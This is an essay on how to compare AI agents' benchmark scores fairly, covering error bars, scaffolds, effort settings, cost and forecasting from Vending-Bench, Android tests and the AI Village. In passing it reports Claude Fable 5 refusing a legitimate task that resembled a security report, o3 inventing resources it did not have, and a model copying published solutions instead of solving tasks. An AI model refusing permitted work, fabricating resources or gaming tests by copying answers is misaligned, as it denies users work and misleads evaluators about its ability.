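The standard error of a success rate is the typical amount by which it misses the true rate through chance. For a success rate p over n independent runs, it is

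√(p(1 − p) / n).

This gives standard errors of 3.4 points for Opus and 4.6 for Sol. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 5.7 points. Opus's lead of 7.9 points is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, but researchers usually want about two. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six.

Even that calculation is too generous, because three attempts at the same task are not independent. If the three attempts always had the same result, each model would have only 21 results, and the lead would shrink to 0.8 standard errors. The true figure is somewhere between the two. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which used 15 tasks with five attempts each, margins of error that ignored this problem should typically have been about 1.5 times as wide. The same ratio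 would put Opus's lead at 0.9 standard errors.

Kryukov and Petrov give a similar warning and advise treating each score as 21 observations with about five points of noise. At an 80% success rate, the noise would be about five points for 63 independent runs, but nearly nine for 21 observations.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a way to recover some precision. When two models attempt the same tasks, they tend to find the same ones hard, so testers can compare them task by task. The standard error of the difference becomes

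√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the models' scores across tasks. With r = 0.5 and 21 results each, Opus's lead over Sol would be 1.1 standard errors. That is weak evidence that Opus is better. Its 27-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash, the lowest-ranked model, exceeds two standard errors even without this correction.

First place is even less certain. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 each finished one run behind Opus. Fable lost three runs because it refused one task whose wording resembled a security report, and without that task it would have scored 95%.

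### When intervals overlap

Google tests agents on 30 Android programming tasks, with five attempts at each. In the 11 November results (Android Developers, *Leaderboard Archive*, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with a success rate of 40.0%. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, ran from 24% to 56% and overlapped with those of the next ten models. The interval would have been about half as wide if all 150 attempts had been independent.

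Overlap doesn't prove that two models are equal, however. Google also publishes the results for each task, which allow the comparison that Miller recommends.

| Sonnet 5.5 compared with | Sonnet's lead | Standard error from the two intervals | Standard error task by task | Lead in task-by-task standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.7 points | 11.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.0 points | 11.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
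| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.3 points | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

Sonnet's lead over Opus could easily be luck, and its lead over Astra is borderline. Its lead over Fable is very unlikely to be luck, although their intervals overlap by 12 points. Sonnet and Fable both failed the same 15 of the 30 tasks on every attempt. Those tasks widen both models' intervals but don't affect the difference between their scores.

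A reader who scans the whole table for differences will still find some false ones. The 17 models form 136 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, about seven pairs would differ by at least two standard errors by chance.

### One copy of each model

In the AI Village's shop contest, Claude Opus 4 received 24 of the 44 orders that went to the four agents. If every order had gone to a random shop, each agent would have averaged 11, with a standard deviation of 2.9, and the chance of any of the four getting 24 or more would have been about one in 9,000.

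But the orders were probably not independent. A fan might buy several times from a favourite agent, or post a link that brings in friends. Suppose the 44 orders came from 11 groups of four, and each group chose one shop at random. The chance that at least one shop got 24 or more orders would then be about one in seven. The shops were also open for different lengths of time, so an equal share isn't quite the right benchmark.

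Even if the difference were certain, it would only show that this copy of Opus sold more than these copies of its rivals. Two copies of one model can behave very differently. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts by Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to change the same program, both at temperature zero, a setting that is supposed to make a model's replies repeatable. The two outputs were identical for 93 tokens, until one copy wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first copy then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and succeeded.

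Scores can vary widely between runs of the same task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports three runs from an identical starting state with scores ranging from 0 to 0.679 out of 1. If two models had each attempted that task once, either could have looked far better than the other.

To conclude that two models differ, testers need to know how much copies of the same model differ. They can't measure this by running one copy of each, however many orders each copy handles. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Reimers and Gurevych that compared one score from each of two identical systems. Up to 26% of the comparisons showed a "significant" difference, when a sound test would have produced about 5%.

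Tekofsky puts the single copy, with its single store of memories, first among the Village's limitations. The others are:

- The scaffold is general-purpose, so it may hide skills that a specialised one would bring out. An agent that can send email through a direct tool might struggle with Gmail's buttons.
- Agents interfere with each other. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken screens made other agents doubt their own computers.
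- Most of the work involves a graphical screen, which was a weak point for models in early 2025.

These problems affect some models more than others, so the Village's ranking could be wrong in either direction, and running the same copies for longer wouldn't correct it. Tekofsky describes the Village's events as existence proofs, which show that an agent can do something but not how often it would do it.

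### Average, best and worst

Sometimes the ranking depends on which statistic the testers chose. On the original Vending-Bench in 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had a higher average balance than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini's worst run was better than Grok's. Someone with a hundred vending machines should probably choose Grok for its higher average, while someone with one machine and little money might reasonably choose Gemini.

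Google's Android results contain a clearer example. All the figures in this table come from the same attempts.

| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 40.0% | 37.3% | 28.0% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Tasks solved in all five attempts | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Average share of each task completed | 80.9% | 85.6% | 82.2% |

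Sonnet has the highest average success rate. But if a task counts only when an agent solves it on every attempt, Opus solved twice as many as Sonnet, and even Astra solved more. When agents are ranked by the share of each task they complete, Sonnet drops from first place to ninth.

The second row matters more when a user can check the work and try again, and the third when nobody will check it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one programming agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five.

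The average doesn't determine the other measures. Khanal and colleagues cite an older result in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at customer-service tasks, but succeeded eight times in a row in 25% of cases. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%. GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

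The best single run is a particularly bad basis for a ranking. On an expense-claim task in SaaS-Bench, Claude Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen also had a run that scored 0.10. Reporting only the best run favors agents with erratic results and agents that get more attempts than their rivals.

### Dividing the variation between model and scaffold

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. The tasks included calculating risk scores, searching long patient histories and dealing with insurance denials on hospital websites. The researchers split each average score into parts:

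score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation.

Averaged over four kinds of task, the choice of model explained 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold 12% and run-to-run variation 18%. The remaining 12% came from the interaction between model and scaffold, meaning that a scaffold can suit one model better than another.

The shares varied a lot between tasks. For searching patient histories, the scaffold and interaction together explained 40%. For long data-processing jobs, which the agents rarely completed, run-to-run variation explained 40% and the model 36%. A ranking based on those jobs would depend on luck about as much as on the models.

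Dan and colleagues found that the model and scaffold together explained only 3% of the variation, which seems to conflict with these figures. Their share is so low because they analysed individual successes and failures, where most of the variation came from the tasks and from chance on each attempt, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks first. Once both task and run-to-run variation are removed, the rest divides up fairly similarly in the two studies.

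| Share of the remaining variation | Medical tasks | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 71% | 80% |
| Scaffold | 15% | 9% |
| Interaction | 15% | 11% |

These shares also depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose.

Scaffolds often affected whether an agent delivered an answer. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, changing the scaffold changed the share of runs in which the same model gave an answer by up to 54 points. On questions that a model answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. With one scaffold, Qwen3.6 ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations, so a ranking based on that scaffold would be a poor measure of Qwen's ability to calculate.

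No scaffold was best for every model, which makes it hard to choose a neutral one. Zhang and colleagues cite a gain of 14 to 16 points on a programming test when Grok 4 moved from a public scaffold to the one built by its developer, xAI. Testing each model in its developer's own scaffold shows what customers can buy, but the score then reflects the developer's skill at building scaffolds as well as the model's abilities.

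### What the agents can look up

The information agents are given can change their ranking in much the same way. In March 2026, Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* (2026) tested 12 agents on 21 tasks in Next.js, a toolkit for building websites, with and without the toolkit's documentation. The table shows six of the agents.

| Model | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 100% |
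| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 52% | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 52% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 52% |

The gap between the best and worst agents fell from 67 points to 48. Weaker models generally gained more, partly because the strongest had little room to improve. Sonnet 4.6 went from 19 points behind GPT-5.4 to five points ahead, a difference of only one task. Much of Sonnet's original deficit evidently came from missing knowledge that a developer could supply in a file.

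MiniMax was an exception. It scored level with GPT-5.2 Codex on the first test but 24 points lower with the documentation, a difference that the first test didn't show. Next.js describes the second column as additional tasks that passed, so part of the improvement may come from the agents getting a second attempt.

Documentation doesn't always help. When Kryukov and Petrov gave GPT-5.6 Luna the Rails guides, it used Rails' built-in features more often, but its success rate barely changed. The tests accepted any working solution, so an agent could pass without knowing those features.

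Open internet access creates a different problem, because an agent may look up the answer instead of working it out. While repairing their programming test, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions word for word in 351 of the tasks it had solved. When they blocked the website, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Blocking such sites makes comparisons of programming ability fairer, even though a programmer at work would be free to search.

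### Effort and cost

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. Kryukov and Petrov left every model at its default, so Opus 5 ran at high effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium.

This could account for Opus's entire lead. Luna, a cheaper relative of Sol, rose from 73% at medium effort to about 86% at high effort and 89% at the next level. The first increase, 13 points, is larger than Opus's 8-point lead over Sol. Kryukov and Petrov don't report a result for Sol at high effort, where it might have caught up with Opus. Luna at high effort also beat Sol at medium, and cost $1.36 for the full set of tasks, compared with about $33 for Sol's 63 runs.

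Running a model at higher effort doesn't always clearly improve its results. Android Developers' *Android Bench 2.0* shows Opus 5.5 solving 32.7% of the Android tasks in October, for $215 per round of 30. In November, at its maximum effort setting, it solved 37.3% for $1,150 per round. Compared task by task, the gain of 4.7 points is less than one standard error, so it might be chance. Effort also complicates Sonnet 5.5's clear win over Fable 5.1, because Sonnet ran at the maximum setting and Fable at least one level below it.

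Dividing the cost of a round by the number of tasks solved gives a very different ranking from the success rate.

| Agent | Average tasks solved per round | Cost per round | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, maximum effort | 12.0 | $1,575 | $131 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 11.2 | $1,150 | $103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October | 9.8 | $215 | $22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | 8.8 | $100 | $11 |
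| GPT-6 Luna, default effort | 3.2 | $5 | $1.70 |

GPT-6.1 Sol solved 13 tasks at least once in its five rounds, which cost about $500 in total. That is more tasks than Sonnet solved in an average round, at a third of the price, but the advantage is usable only if someone can tell which attempts worked.

Luna's low cost is harder to interpret. Android Developers warn that an agent that gives up early looks cheap, and recommend comparing costs only between models with similar success rates. Luna may also have solved only the easiest tasks, in which case spending more on repeated attempts would not complete the others.

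The scaffold also affects cost. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another, although its success rates differed by no more than two points. Changing the scaffold could therefore change which model does better at equal cost.

### Designing a fair comparison

To test whether model A is better at selling goods than model B, experimenters could start every run with a fresh copy that has an empty memory, new accounts and no followers. They could assign shops, starting days and groups of potential customers at random, much as Anthropic randomly assigned models to people in Project Deal. Hiding the number of past sales would help keep early luck from attracting more buyers.

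The number of copies depends on how much their results vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance, each model needs about

16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

runs. Bjarnason and colleagues' figures follow this rule. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an agent needs about nine full rounds of their 500 programming tasks to detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. If profits vary by $60 between copies of the same model, detecting a $60 difference takes 16 copies of each model, and detecting a $30 difference takes 64.

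Repeating the same task eventually stops helping, because the choice of tasks also adds uncertainty. In an example by Miller where success rates are spread evenly across tasks from 0% to 100%, making two attempts per task instead of one cuts the variance by a third, but unlimited attempts would cut it by only two-thirds. Testing agents on several kinds of shop and product would therefore be better than repeating one shop many times.

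The experimenters should also use more than one scaffold. Hardy and colleagues divide the noise in a ranking of models into

T / n + C / m + R / (n × m),

where n is the number of tasks, m the number of scaffolds, T the variance from models suiting particular tasks, C the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and R everything else. Suppose the real differences between models have a variance of 1, and T = 2, C = 1 and R = 3. A test with 100 tasks in one scaffold has a reliability of 0.49. Using 1,000 tasks raises it only to 0.50, while 25 tasks in each of four scaffolds raise it to 0.74 with no more runs than the first test. These values are invented, but Hardy and colleagues project a similar gain from variety in real data. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

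Experimenters should run each model at several effort settings, so that they can compare the models at equal cost as well as at their best. They should also choose the main statistic before seeing any results. Otherwise they could pick whichever one favours the model they expected to win.

To measure what a model adds to a group, the experimenters could run both models alone, then put each in the same role on otherwise identical teams. The average profits might look like this invented example.

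| Setting | With A | With B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | $120 | $80 | $40 |
| On team X | $200 | $190 | $10 |
| On team Y | $210 | $150 | $60 |

Working alone, A outsells B by $40. A adds a lot to team Y but little to team X, perhaps because a teammate there already does what A does best. If the experimenters had observed only A on team X and B on team Y, they would have seen a difference of $50 without knowing how much came from the teammates. Swapping A and B between the teams separates the agents' effect from that of their teammates.

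With 16 runs in each of the six conditions, this design needs 96 campaigns, and more if it also tests different scaffolds or effort settings. That is feasible in a simulated market. With real fundraisers, the same donors would soon tire of hearing from AI agents, and later campaigns would raise less regardless of which model ran them.

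## What do the gaps tell us about future agents?

Even a well-measured gap describes agents on one date, and developers replace their models every few months. A forecaster can therefore learn more from the best score on a test, which shows what somebody can already build, than from the average, which depends on how many small or outdated models the testers included. In the PlanBench-XL retail test, for example, small models pulled the median down to 11%, while the best model scored 77%.

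Other models also quickly gain the abilities that only the best model had. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, scores 156.2, higher than any earlier model. By mid-August, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had released higher-scoring models, and OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna had matched it. Some of these differences are smaller than the index's margin of error, but most of the large developers seem to have caught up within about half a year.

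### Turning a gap into time

Dividing a gap by the leaders' rate of progress gives a rough idea of how much time it represents:

time = gap / leaders' improvement per month.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 on Vending-Bench 2, the simulated year of running a vending machine, 46% more than Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* (2026), a language model's summary of Andon Labs' page about the test, puts the leading models' improvement at $693 a month. At that rate, the $2,540 gap equals 3.7 months of improvement. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 79 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

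The same gap represents less time when progress is faster. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A five-point gap would equal ten months of progress at 6 points a year, but a little over four months at 14.

Looking up when a leader first reached the follower's score gives the lag without assuming a steady rate of progress. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index in July 2026, 5.1 points below the leader, Claude Fable 5. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of 134 days. The first model to score at least as high as Kimi was GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released 133 days before Kimi. The two estimates agree so closely partly by luck, since the 90% confidence interval for Kimi's score alone is about five points wide,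 or four months of progress.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compares models that anyone can download with those that only their developers can run, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between them by almost a factor of two, compared with private ones. A lag of four months on public tests could therefore mean a lag of nearly eight on questions that developers haven't seen.

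Reaching the leader's current level also takes much less time than overtaking the leader. The Vending-Bench summary puts Chinese models 141 days behind the leaders but improving by $1,004 a month, compared with the leaders' $693. At the leaders' rate, 141 days is a gap of about $3,200. The Chinese models would earn as much as the current leaders in a little over three months. But because the leaders would also keep improving, the gap would shrink by only $311 a month, so overtaking them would take about ten months, which fits the summary's projected date of February 2027.

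### A year of Vending-Bench 2 leaders

The trend of $693 a month turned out to be too low.

| Date | New leader | Average final balance | Gain over previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $2,540 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $2,919 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $245 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $4,333 |
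| mid-November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | $969 |

The first four dates are the models' release dates, and the last two are when their results appeared. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) called Opus 5's balance a record, though its lead over Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

The leading balance tripled in a year, an average gain of about $917 a month. At that rate, Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini 3 Pro equals 2.8 months of progress instead of 3.7. The forecast for Chinese models is far more fragile because it depends on a small difference between two growth rates. If they kept improving by $1,004 a month, they would close the gap by only $87 a month, and overtaking the leaders would take about three years instead of ten months.

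Other forecasters have underestimated progress recently. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions its author made in mid-January, including one about the length of software tasks that agents could complete half the time. By early March, the author already considered that prediction clearly too conservative.

A forecast also depends on whether growth is linear or exponential. If the leading balance keeps rising by $917 a month, it will take more than four years to reach the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could earn. If it keeps tripling every year, it will take about 15 months. The six record scores are too few to show which pattern fits better, and some of the differences between them could be due to chance.

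Newer models can also do worse. Claude Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7 and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index, but earned much less from the vending machine. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

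Part of the problem was the reasoning effort setting. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 at the same setting. This filled its context window, so it had to condense its history more than twice as often. At a lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects it improved because it could remember more.

Converting this gap into time doesn't make sense. Opus 4.8 earned less than $7,343, which at $693 a month would put it at least five months behind a model six weeks older. Changing a setting immediately recovered part of the difference.

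### How long do leads last?

Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led its index for roughly a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Most leads have been shorter than that. Twelve models took and lost the lead between September 2024 and June 2026, holding it for a median of 52 days, based on the release dates in Epoch's data. Gemini 2.5 Pro led for only 16 days. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 and still held it when Epoch collected the data on 1 September.

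Companies hold the lead for longer than their models do, because the model that replaces the leader often comes from the same company. OpenAI led the index from April to November 2025 with four successive models, and from December 2025 to June 2026 with four more. Anthropic led on Vending-Bench 2 from February 2026 until GPT-6 Astra's results in September. A new leading model within a few months is therefore a much safer prediction than a new leading company.

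The leading companies' models score close together on ordinary tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares them on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. In the previous year's report, the top four were about 97 points apart.

Arena's scores resemble chess ratings. Under the standard chess formula, the chance that people prefer the higher-rated model is

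1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference in ratings. The 22 points between Anthropic and OpenAI mean that people would prefer Anthropic's reply about 53% of the time, while a 97-point lead would mean 64%. In tests of tax, mortgage, finance and legal work, as few as three percentage points separated the top 15 models.

The 53% preference and the 46% higher balance are consistent with the idea that small differences in skill add up over a long task. But they're on different scales, so we can't use them to calculate exactly how much more agents differ than chatbots. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers may partly adapt their models to Arena, which could make the models look more alike than they are.

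### Does general ability predict agent results?

Across many models, scores on different tests tend to agree. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, although the lowest was 0.46. But if the models are so close on ordinary tests, their scores may not be much use for predicting which will make the best agent.

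The wide range of models inflates some of these correlations. Results on METR's software tasks run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Someone choosing between this month's leading models should expect less agreement between tests.

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested directly whether cheap questions can predict agents' scores. They started with 19 tests of skills such as planning, writing code and following instructions, which contain about 60,000 questions in total. For each of four agent benchmarks, they picked a small set of questions on which models' results best matched their results as agents. A model's predicted score is then

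w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is the model's score on one question and each w is a weight that the researchers estimated from other models. They used 14 models, leaving out one at a time and predicting its score from the rest.

The average error was under four percentage points, and the method correctly picked the better of two models about 85% of the time. The 14 models form 91 pairs, so it got about 14 pairs wrong. The predictions cost less than 1% as much as running the agents.

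This is good evidence that much of an agent's performance comes from skills that ordinary tests can measure. But an error of four points is about as large as many gaps between leading models. Three of the four agent benchmarks were about programming, and the fourth consisted of questions with definite answers, so none required an agent to find customers or keep a business going. The method also requires existing agent scores, which a forecaster won't have for an entirely new kind of task.

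Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written shortly after Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, examines differences between models that general ability doesn't explain. It looks for weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half the variation. The second, which is unrelated to the first, gives high weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second sum were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

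The second pattern was only borderline significant, and researchers don't agree on how many such patterns there are. *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 study that found three underlying abilities in language models and another study that found only one. Still, the "Claudiness" pattern fits the AI Village's shop contest well.

| Shopkeeper | Epoch index | Profit in the 2025 shop contest |
|---|---|---|
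| o3 | 147.1 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145.8 | $22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | $68 |

Both Claude models made more money than both of their rivals despite scoring lower on general ability, so a forecaster who relied only on the general index would have ranked the shopkeepers badly. Both were also among the five most Claude-like models in Epoch's analysis. This pattern could be a coincidence, since there were only four agents and 44 orders.

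The index's record on Vending-Bench 2 is mixed.

| Model | Epoch index | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | below $7,343 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | $11,182 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | $9,619 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | $7,524 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | below $7,343 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | $6,144 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | $8,018 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | $5,478 |

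The three OpenAI models earned more as their general scores rose, by roughly $760 per point. The Claude models' earnings rose, fell and rose again. Opus 4.7 earned nearly 80% more than GPT-5.4, which had about the same general score, while Fable 5 had the highest general score in the table but earned less than Opus 4.6. General scores would have predicted OpenAI's next result fairly well but Anthropic's poorly.

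### Early and late 2025 agents in the AI Village

A developer's newer models can quickly lose the weaknesses of its older ones, as the AI Village's first year showed. According to Tekofsky, GPT-5.2 didn't share o3's habits of getting distracted by spreadsheets and making up resources such as a phone and a budget, and Gemini 3 Pro got through setbacks without the despair of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Tekofsky also compared how much work two Claude models did on the same goals. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 8, and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum to Sonnet's 8. Anthropic had released the two models nine months apart. If the pace of work doubles in nine months, an agent that works 50% faster than another is about five months ahead, by the formula

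time = doubling time × log₂(ratio).

These figures measure how much the agents did, not how well, and they come from only one copy of each model. The same formula would put Opus 4 almost two years ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the shop contest, because Opus 4 made nearly six times the profit. That can't be right, because much of Gemini's trouble came from misclicking.

Upgraded models still behaved oddly at times. Gemini 3 Pro emptied its inbox by archiving every email at once, and during a chess game it seemed to think that a tired human who needed coffee was operating its computer. Late-2025 agents also tended to become less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. Better agents don't always get better results from the public either. In 2026, for example, they raised a smaller sum.

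### Two ways to read a large spread

One view is that a large gap between models previews what all the leading models will soon do. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In that world, rival models should match a leading agent within months, even on tasks they were never trained for.

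The other view is that spreads reflect lasting differences in how companies train their models. In what Epoch calls the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. On this view, models have improved at most things together because customers want them to and developers have paid for it. If this is right, a company's models should keep the same strengths and weaknesses relative to their general ability, and rivals should catch up on a skill only after working on it. A company could also lose its lead in a skill by neglecting it.

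The succession of leaders in the vending-machine results supports the first view in one important way, since competitors could match Claude's advantage, whatever its source, within a year. Claude's lead looked secure in the spring of 2026, but by November models from OpenAI and Google were earning about 40% more than any Claude model had.

The declines of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are harder to explain if a single ability determines performance on every task, because both models were better than Opus 4.7 on general tests. The effort setting explains only part of Opus 4.8's result. Claude's strong results in the Village in 2025 also fit the second view, since Anthropic was concentrating on programming agents. But training models for agentic work doesn't necessarily improve them at every kind of agentic work.

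Agent scores probably depend on both general progress, which raises nearly every developer's results, and training choices, which can put a company ahead or behind on a particular kind of task for a few generations. Forecasters could check this by predicting each new model's agent score from its general index before anyone runs the test. If companies have lasting strengths, the predictions should be consistently too low for some companies and too high for others. Otherwise, each company's errors should change direction from one model to the next.

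Epoch AI points out that the best test would use tasks unlike anything in the training data, but outsiders don't know what the companies train on. A company could have trained its model by having it run simulated shops thousands of times. A high vending-machine score would then be weak evidence that the model could run a theatre or organise a conference.

The two views lead to similar forecasts for next year's best agents as long as developers keep investing in many skills at once. The forecasts differ more if investment slows. In a deep world, one improvement could still make agents better at many jobs. In a contingent world, agents would keep improving only at the tasks companies still paid to improve, so an agent's lead on a neglected task could last for years.
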